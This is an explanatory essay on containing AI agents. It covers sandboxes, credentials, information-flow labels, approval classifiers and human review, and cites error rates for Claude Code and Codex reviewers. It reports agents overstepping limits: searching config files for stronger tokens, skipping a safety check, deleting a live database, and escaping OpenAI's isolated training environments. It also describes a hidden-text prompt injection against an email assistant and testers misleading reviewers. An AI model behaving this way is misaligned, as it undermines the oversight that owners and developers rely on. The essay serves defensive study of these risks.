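Suppose the owner of the online shop asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, which seems to come from a supplier, contains an instruction in white text on a white background to forward the latest password-reset email to an outside address and then delete both messages. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack in which an agent obeys text that it was only supposed to read. The owner can't check for it without reading all the email, which the assistant was supposed to do.

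A sandbox limits what the assistant's actions can reach once they run. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code distinguishes this from permission settings, which determine whether the agent asks before acting. In a sandbox without access to the rest of the owner's laptop, the assistant can't leak customer files or saved passwords stored there. But the assistant needs the mailbox for its task, so the sandbox has to allow access to the mailbox, and the forwarding would still work.

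Narrow credentials solve that problem. A credential is whatever lets the assistant log in, often a long code called a token. If the owner gives the assistant a token that allows only reading, the mail server rejects requests to forward or delete messages, regardless of why the assistant makes them. For a summary, this is probably the best single protection, because the task never requires sending anything.

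Limiting the permissions of an assistant's token works only if the assistant can't find a more powerful one. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and started searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. Access that is too broad can cause serious damage. Wang and colleagues report that in July 2025 a Replit agent deleted a live database during a development task because its sandbox allowed it to write to live systems.

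Even with read-only access, the assistant could leak the reset link by opening a web page on the attacker's server and putting the link in the page's address. The attacker would find it in the server's records. A network limit prevents this by allowing connections only to listed servers, in this case the mail server and those of the company that runs the AI model. The list has to be short, because if it includes a site where anyone can post, such as GitHub, the assistant could publish the link there.

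If the owner also wants the assistant to answer customers, a read-only token is too strict. Rules that always deny a particular action can partly replace it. For example, a rule can block the forwarding tool while leaving the reply tool available. In Claude Code, these deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips permission prompts.

Deny rules are much weaker when they identify dangerous commands by their wording. A rule against the delete command `rm` doesn't stop `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that does the same thing. Zhong and colleagues found a related loophole in 77 reports. In some of them, a rule stopped the agent's file-reading tool from opening a file, so the agent opened it with a shell command instead. It's safer to attach the rule to the file or account that needs protection, so that it applies to every command.

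### Holding changes until someone accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built a system called YoloFS that sits between an agent and the computer's files and makes changes easy to undo. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a holding area and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had been made. At the end, the user sees a list of everything that would change and accepts or rejects it. The agent can't accept its own changes.

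YoloFS also saves the state of the files after each command and shows the agent what the command did, so the agent can restore an earlier state if something looks wrong. Reading a secret can't be reversed, so when the agent tries to read a file without a settled rule, YoloFS blocks the read until the user decides. If the user doesn't answer in time, the read fails.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the damage as normal in the other three, including one where a release script deleted the source code, but the original files were still intact.

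Those three cases still depend on a person noticing the problem in the final list. That should be easier than judging a raw command, because the list shows what happened. But the test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted folder would be much harder to spot among 300 changed files. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced how often the agent needed the user from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task, and the agent succeeded about as often as before (99% and 98%).

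The trash folder in the shop's email already works this way for deleted messages. For forwarded messages, the mail program would have to hold each one before sending it, and the owner would have to look at it while it was held.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

The protections so far limit what the assistant can do after it reads the malicious line. Another approach keeps the line away from the part of the system that makes decisions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a design by Simon Willison that uses two AI models. The first receives the owner's request, makes a plan and uses the tools, but never reads the email. The second, which has no tools, reads the email and returns text.

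For the summary, the first model would plan to fetch this morning's messages, have the second model summarise each one, and display the results. The second model might read the hidden line and try to obey it, but it couldn't forward anything. This design limits the assistant's actions but doesn't ensure that its summaries are true. If the hidden line claimed that the supplier had a new bank account, the summary might repeat this, and the owner might pay the wrong person.

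Answering email is harder, because text from one message may end up in another. *Information-flow control* deals with this by labelling every piece of data with where it came from or who may see it. In a simple version, each piece has a list of permitted readers. When the assistant writes something using pieces a and b, the result gets only the readers that both lists share:

readers(new text) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

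The system then sends the new text only to people on that text's list. The supplier's message might list the owner and the supplier as readers, and the password-reset email only the owner. Anything based on both can go only to the owner, so the attacker gets nothing, however persuasive the hidden line is.

The same rule would block a harmless reply that tells the supplier a delivery date from a private email. Somebody has to make an exception for delivery dates, which an attacker may exploit. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine those relaxations. Some designs are less strict from the start. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one that lets agents process untrusted data freely and blocks only specific dangerous uses of it.

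CaMeL, a system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, combines the two models with labels, and the first model writes its plan as a program. It did well on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt-injection attacks. But the design has a limitation that better labels can't remove. If the owner asks the assistant to do whatever the accountant's latest email requests, the first model can't plan the task without reading the email, which could then mislead it.

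Wang and colleagues found that 16 of the 21 agent products they examined let users limit what the agent can reach, and 14 let them write rules, but none let users label data as trusted or untrusted. They think the main obstacle is that labelling forces people to think about where each piece of data came from, which isn't how most people think about their work. This may help explain why labelling has remained mostly academic.

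### OpenAI's training without the internet

Network limits can also protect the outside world from a model that is still in training. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (October 2026) reported that the company was doing so after a series of incidents. OpenAI gave a fuller account on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI now trains models in isolated environments without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. If a model does reach the internet, the work pauses automatically, without waiting for someone to decide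 how serious the breach is.

A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Output from the most capable research models also stops if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. This is sensible, because otherwise disabling Control Room would also remove the protection. In other cases, someone or something still has to give the instruction, and a computer can send a lot of data in 35 seconds.

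OpenAI acknowledges that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models, so it combines isolation with monitoring. On the day OpenAI published its account, California announced a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents had escaped from testing environments. Models also get access to the internet and company systems when employees begin using them. OpenAI also says its stricter evidence requirements slow down releases.

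### Blocked work and ways around the rules

Strict rules take effort to set up and get in the way of ordinary work. Anthropic notes that any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks a sandbox's isolation. Of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 41 involved sandboxes that didn't fit the work, some of which blocked tests, builds or access to a graphics processor.

Many coding tools respond to a blocked command by offering to run it outside the sandbox. Codex did this in all 11 tasks with hidden damage. The user then has to judge a bare command again, with more pressure to approve it because the work has stopped. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers like this push people to turn the sandbox off completely.

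A tool can also enforce a rule without exceptions, but then some work doesn't get done. Google's Gemini command-line tool completed 75% of the 112 routine file tasks, while the other tools completed 96% to 100%. Gemini's rate was lower mostly because its built-in policy blocked access to files outside the project folder.

Agents also look for ways around obstacles without any malicious instruction. In one case Anthropic describes, a command for releasing software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Using that option should therefore require a credential that the agent doesn't have.

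The hardest problem is that a fixed rule can't account for circumstances that whoever wrote it didn't foresee. Several coding agents are allowed to change any file in the project folder, which is convenient but risky when the folder contains passwords or a week of unsaved work. Zhong and colleagues identified such rigid policies, too loose or too strict for the task, as a contributing cause in 130 reports. Having an AI model write the rules doesn't solve this yet. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose automatically written rules covered only 71% of what was needed.

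### A drug alert that was almost impossible to override

A randomised trial measured what happened when hospitals replaced a warning with a block. The block applied to prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions" known to matter. It seemed an ideal case for a rule because the danger was real and software could easily detect the combination.

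Strom and colleagues ran the trial at two Philadelphia hospitals and published it in 2010. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes the design. The researchers randomly divided 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners into two groups. When someone in the first group ordered one of the drugs for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together, a window appeared and the system blocked the order. The clinician could get around the block by recording that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia, or by telephoning the pharmacist. The second group continued with the hospitals' usual practice, in which pharmacists called prescribers about the combination.

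The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Near-total block | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 | 128 |

That effect is far larger than those of most of the warnings in earlier sections. But the researchers also found four patients in the first group whose treatment was delayed, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed, but the trial ended early, after about six months.

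The hospitals' ethics board had objected to the trial for the opposite reason. It thought the block was so obviously beneficial that denying it to the second group would be unethical. It allowed the trial on the condition that somebody monitored patients for harm, and that monitoring revealed the delays.

The main measure couldn't have revealed the four delays, because it counted every abandoned order as a success, whether the order was dangerous or necessary. Four delays among 111 abandoned orders is about one in 28, and there may have been others that nobody found. The trial compared prescribing rather than bleeding, so we can't tell from it whether the block prevented more harm than it risked.

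The patients waited a long time even though a call to the pharmacist would have taken minutes. Perhaps some clinicians thought the block was final, or handed the patient over to a colleague who didn't know about it. A formal process for exceptions doesn't help if people under pressure don't use it.

At the time of publication, the hospitals had a pharmacist call whenever someone ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year were still receiving the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. That is less than one a day, so a pharmacist has time to consider each case properly.

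### When a rule can replace a judgment

A system can enforce a rule that someone can write beforehand in terms software can check, such as "connect only to the mail server," but not one like "don't do anything the owner would regret." Many judgments are partly checkable. For example, a database lookup can usually confirm that a cited paper exists, but not that it supports a claim.

Exceptions also need to be rare, or at least cheap. Suppose a share q of the actions that a rule blocks would have caused harm H, and each of the others was legitimate and costs D in delay. The rule is worthwhile if

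q × H > (1 − q) × D

If one blocked action in ten is harmful and each exception takes a five-minute phone call, the rule delays nine harmless actions by a total of 45 minutes for each harmful action it stops. That delay is worth accepting if the harm is a deleted customer database. If each exception takes three days, the total is 27 days. Shortening the exception process can therefore help as much as improving the rule.

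The exception process has to be safe as well as quick. A button marked "run anyway" is quick, but it brings back the permission prompt. If someone loses a security key, a second registered key is a better backup than a texted code because it gives the same protection against fake sites. If an agent needs to change the live database, the shop could require a different person to issue a credential that covers one change and expires after an hour. The agent must not be able to issue the credential itself.

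When a task only partly meets these conditions, a rule can still limit what an agent can do. The shop's agent can delete anything in a copy of the code without approval prompts, as long as nothing reaches customers without a separate decision by a person or an AI reviewer.

Strom argued that hospitals should evaluate this kind of software as they would a drug, including its side effects. For the shop, that would mean recording how many attacks its rules stopped, which legitimate actions they blocked, and how long the blocked work waited.

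## When should an AI model make the judgment instead of a person?

Ordinary software can't enforce a rule like "don't do anything the owner would regret", but a language model can estimate whether an action would break it. Claude Code's classifier does this in auto mode. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked about the same share of planted commands throughout a session, while the testers refused fewer as it went on. The classifier does much worse when the user hasn't made clear what the agent may touch.

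### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's own permission rules, except for very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command. It then approves most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, which version control can usually reverse. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands.

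The classifier works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no to whether an action should be blocked, and is told to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it considers the same information again and reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases of overreach. Adding the second stage reduced false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

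The second stage therefore makes the classifier more lenient. It also seems to help the classifier tell the two kinds of action apart, since d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. But with only 52 cases of overreach, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

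The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve something it should block. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, because they might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans those and warns the agent about suspicious text. The classifier did worse on overreach when Anthropic gave it the explanations and the results of the agent's actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the classifier missed less but blocked things users had plainly requested.

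Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the code. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete several. The classifier should block this, because the developer may have meant only the copies on one laptop. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite a project's history.

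When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells Claude why and instructs it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of the job. Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier returns no usable answer.

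This means most false blocks do little harm, which matters because the chance of one grows with each reviewed action. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions requiring review has about a one-in-three chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

Codex starts with a sandbox, and its reviewing model handles only requests to go beyond it. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the reviewing model denied seven requests. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

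OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that sees the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier actions, and can look things up for itself. It can find out who owns a file before letting the agent delete it. But it also reads more text that an attacker may have written.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review stopped 99.3% of invented prompt-injection cases that involved running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The figure fell to 90.2% when they included cases of deleting or tampering with data, though they considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. Testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. It also can't stop harm inside the sandbox, because actions there don't need its approval.

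A user can overrule a denial, but only for that exact action and one retry, which the reviewer also checks. These limits prevent a careless click from granting permission for later actions.

### Evidence from attacks and real sessions

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review.

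This comparison is weak evidence of which reviewer is better, because the underlying models differed so much. Without any review, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so the classifier had very few successful attacks to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without review, and Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of these. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks.

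To test the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. In a retest, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Those rates combine the attacks Anthropic had seen with others Apollo had kept secret. On the secret ones, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore extended to attacks Anthropic hadn't studied. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes also led to more false blocks.

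Among the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm was also rarer in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Harm counted as serious if it was roughly as bad as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. Auto mode did better at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

These percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged, as well as on how people use the two modes. Suppose the systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps for milder problems. Then, per 100,000 sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto-mode sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

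### When the user hasn't said where to stop

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. The AmPermBench benchmark tests this with 128 tasks that have a clear goal but unclear limits. In one example, the user wants old files from a range of tickets deleted but doesn't specify whose files, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own.

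Ji, Li and colleagues ran the benchmark on Claude Code in April (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that were out of scope. This was partly because the classifier doesn't review edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. For example, when the usual command for deleting files was missing, agents often edited the file that kept track of them instead. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did review.

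In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the same benchmark. Their results for Claude Code complete this list of its classifier's published error rates:

| Month in 2026 | What the classifier judged | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
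| March | Real overreach and ordinary work at Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| April | Ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| August | Planted commands in the experiment with testers | 11% | Not reported |
| August | Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| November | Ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |

The tests are too different to show a trend. The classifier did far better when an action was plainly dangerous than when it was an ordinary action on the wrong person's files. Codex's reviewer approved 93% of the out-of-scope actions in the November test, and Qwen Code's approved 80%, but each judged a different set of actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the products.

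Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so careful reading couldn't have revealed it. They then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular person and project. They had the products judge the same recorded actions with and without that sentence.

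| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers hadn't just become more suspicious. When the agents restarted the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't achieve this. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever a request reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

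More information did help once the limits were clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in the result of an earlier lookup. When the limits were stated but those results were hidden, a range of models missed 60% of the cancellations that went too far, compared with 4% when the results were visible. Anthropic hides such results from its classifier, which protects it from attackers but makes it miss more of these cancellations.

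These failures would be less common in ordinary work than in AmPermBench, where the requests are deliberately ambiguous. The added sentences left nothing out because they came from the answer key, whereas a busy developer would forget some limits. Still, the developer usually knows whose branches the agent may delete, and a model has to be told. This supports Wang and colleagues' objection that a reviewing model has to guess at intentions only the user knows.

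### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong code

A code reviewer can face the same difficulty when a change looks right and passes its tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 AI-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, and could read the code and run its own tests.

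| Model and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Sonnet 5.5, the third model, accepted between 49% and 65% of the wrong changes. If one change in six were wrong, reviewing with Opus at medium effort would raise the share of correct code among accepted changes from 83% to 91%. That improvement is worth ten cents a change, but merging code on the reviewer's approval alone would be risky.

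Some of the apparent misses may be reasonable decisions. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the model described the defect. An AI model that checked the original problem reports judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the report hadn't asked for what the stricter test required. It found only six where the report clearly had, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those. Six changes are too few to rely on, and no people reviewed the same changes, so the experiment can't show whether a human reviewer would have done better.

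OpenAI lets its AI code reviewer miss somewhat more flaws so that it raises fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a check that raises too many. A check can protect more code overall if developers keep using it, even if it catches a smaller share of the flaws.

### Comparing expected losses

To choose between reviewers, we can estimate what each one costs on average per request:

expected loss = p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)fB + r

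Here p is the base rate of dangerous requests, c is the catch rate, L is the loss from a miss, f is the false-block rate, B is the loss from a wrong block, and r is the loss from running the review. The first term is the harm from dangerous requests that the review misses, and the second is the loss from interrupting good work. With no review, the expected loss is pL.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a wrong block costs $2 of delay. The catch rates for the testers and the classifier come from Anthropic's experiment, and the classifier's false-block rate comes from its test in March. The testers' false-block rate is unknown, so the 3% is an assumption based on how often Claude Code users refuse prompts. The careful person is hypothetical. At an assumed wage of $72 an hour, a ten-second quick look costs 20 cents and a one-minute careful look costs $1.20. The classifier's assumed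 cost of 2 cents is close to what *Shall We Approve?* measured per task for its AI approver.

| Reviewer | c | f | r | Expected loss if L = $5,000 | Expected loss if L = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | $0 | $5.00 | $100.00 |
| Person like the testers | 13.6% | 3% | $0.20 | $4.58 | $86.66 |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.4% | $0.02 | $0.58 | $11.03 |
| Careful person | 95% | 3% | $1.20 | $1.51 | $6.26 |

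The classifier is a better choice than the hurried person whatever the stakes, because it catches more, blocks less and costs less. The careful person becomes the better choice once a miss would cost more than about $20,500. A request that could erase the shop's customer database is worth a minute of someone's full attention. Reviewing every command this way would be a poor use of time, and after 50 of them the person might no longer be careful.

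These results depend on catch rates that hold only for certain kinds of request. If the classifier did as badly as it did on ambiguous requests in November, its expected loss at the lower stakes would rise from $0.58 to $3.46, even if ambiguous requests were no more likely than others to be dangerous. The formula also treats p and c as fixed, but an attacker who finds something the classifier misses can use it against many users. People are a less predictable target because what they miss varies from person to person and from day to day.

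### What a second, human check adds

In Anthropic's experiment, having a person check what the classifier let through would have helped little. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Under the assumptions above, if each miss costs $5,000, those extra catches would save about 3 cents per request. The human check would cost about 26 cents per request, including the cost of wrongly blocked requests. It would save money overall only if a miss cost more than about $46,000.

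The testers apparently tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 experiments. Even if the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the combined rate would have reached only 90.5%.

*Shall We Approve?* gives two examples of how this can happen. In one, a deployment tool that the user had asked the agent to run also overwrote some source code. In the other, a routine database update also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both commands because they were exactly what the user had requested, and a person reading them would have had no more reason to object. Running the database update in a sandbox first revealed the damage, because the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes. A second reviewer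 is much more useful when it has evidence the first one lacked.

Adding another AI model has the same limitation. In the code-review experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the two together would have rejected about 42, but they rejected only 34 because both rejected the same 22. Two models from one company may share training data and tendencies, though some changes are probably harder for any reviewer.

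### Showing people only the hard cases

The testers saw an ordinary stream of prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge a few requests that a model had picked out. People would probably do better with those. Testers did better early in a session, so seeing fewer prompts might keep people closer to that higher catch rate. Dangerous requests would also be less rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier would block about 89 dangerous requests and 400 harmless ones out of every 100,000. If people reviewed only the blocked requests, nearly one in five would be dangerous, and the radiologists in the breast-screening study missed far fewer cancers when cancer was common.

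A person who sees only blocked requests can't catch what the classifier missed, and may undo some of what it caught. In Yan's study, people approved 46% of the overreach a model referred to them, although the prompts didn't explain the model's concern. If people approved the same share of the classifier's correct blocks, the combined catch rate would fall from 89% to about 48%. Claude Code guards against this for the most serious actions. For instance, the classifier never approves sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

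To reduce the misses, people would have to see some requests that the classifier was inclined to allow. Choosing those on which its two stages disagreed would barely concentrate the dangerous ones. In the March test, that group contained about 10% of the overreach and 8% of the ordinary work. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, people would again be reviewing almost entirely harmless prompts, some 8,100 in every 100,000 requests, of which only about ten would be dangerous.

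It makes sense to choose between the model and a person based on what the person knows or what is at stake. Yang and colleagues recommend that agents ask for clarification when the limits of a task are unclear, though they didn't measure how often this would interrupt people. For example, a developer can answer "Should I delete only your branches, or everyone's?" in a second, and the answer covers every deletion that follows.

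Some companies already use the stakes of an action to decide whether a person should review it. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes three of Anthropic's customers, presumably chosen because they like the product. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a tool in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At the software company Gusto, an engineer uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when the agent is changing live systems. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, even though people caught few dangerous commands in its own experiment. This advice is sound only if the person reviews those changes much more carefully than the people in the experiment did.

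## What is lost when people stop making these judgments, and what does the law require?

People would have added almost nothing to the classifier's catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, so companies could drop most approvals and still catch nearly as many dangerous actions. There are better reasons to keep people involved, which a catch rate doesn't measure. People keep a skill by using it, they learn how a system behaves by reading what it does, and someone has to answer for the damage it causes.

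### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's agents wear down the abilities oversight depends on. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than its users can read them, and those users are also trying to get a job done. They start approving automatically and get less practice at weighing evidence and spotting mistakes. If the agent's maker then trains the model on those approvals, a tired person's click counts as positive feedback, and the model may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to give the overseer's attention and skill as much weight as the agent's abilities.

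The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is stronger than the evidence for it. Much of that evidence comes from people who used AI for tasks such as writing an essay, not from people supervising an agent. Some accounts of fatigue come from blogs and an anonymous Reddit post. The effect on training is a hypothesis, though OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up clicks makes it plausible.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and following a plan while it runs is much harder than judging a web page. That's true, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, which may mean some already have.

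Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but don't accept the objection that they would be enough, because a better display doesn't relieve fatigue and people may trust a wrong explanation. They also reject the idea that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary, partly because much of that training relies on the same unreliable human approval.

### Six kinds of support for the overseer

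Mitchell and colleagues sort dozens of ways to support overseers into six groups. They mostly cite research from other fields and rarely give the size of an effect. The evidence column here also draws on experiments from earlier sections.

| Kind of support | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | People record their own decision before seeing the AI's, or answer "what evidence would change your mind?" | Making people think first can reduce overreliance on AI, but they may dislike it |
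| Decision design | The agent asks only about actions that need a person, and shows related changes together | Mixed: Hossain's fuller prompts helped, but people who wrote their own rules in Yan's study did worse |
| Behavioural monitoring | Seeded tests, and alerts when reviews get faster but approvals don't fall | Airports use seeded tests routinely, but some of the other measures are new proposals |
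| Training | People regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention fades | Little on agents, and phishing training had a small effect |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts | Breaks restore attention in laboratory watchkeeping |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and don't gain from approving | Mostly argument, plus research on accountability |

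Seeded tests are the most useful item on the list because they show whether the other changes work. For example, a company could give half its reviewers breaks and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

Monitoring reviewers also has drawbacks, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may use the data to judge performance. People also learn to satisfy the measure. If a company flagged every approval made in under five seconds, its developers would soon learn to wait six seconds before approving, whether or not they had reviewed the work carefully.

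### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something unusual happens. But those operators then lose the practice they would need in an emergency and know less about what the plant was doing just before it failed. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

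The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for spotting these growths in late 2021. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

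The clinics used the date to decide which examinations would have AI help, so doctors weren't saving the software for difficult patients. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never got the software, so something else may have changed at the same time. The clinics also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

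Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but got used to having the software point things out, and so looked less carefully without it. Patients would be harmed either way, but a habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that the loss of skills is a more urgent problem with AI than it was with calculators, which took a generation to weaken mental arithmetic. In 2023 the best AI system fixed under 5% of the software problems in a standard test, and leading systems now fix well over 90% of the problems in a human-checked version of that test. Better models give people less reason to practise programming, even though they don't make anyone forget how to do it.

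The risk of losing skills is not a good argument for keeping permission prompts. A developer who clicks "allow" 50 times a day isn't practising programming, and could lose the skill just as quickly with the prompts as without them. Fixing a bug without AI once a week would probably preserve more of the skill.

### Testing whether people understand what they approved

Even a skilled programmer can fail to understand a particular code change. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They are most concerned about AI companies whose models help build the next models. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised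 and approved the result. This definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Using AI can also keep people from gaining an understanding in the first place. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster.

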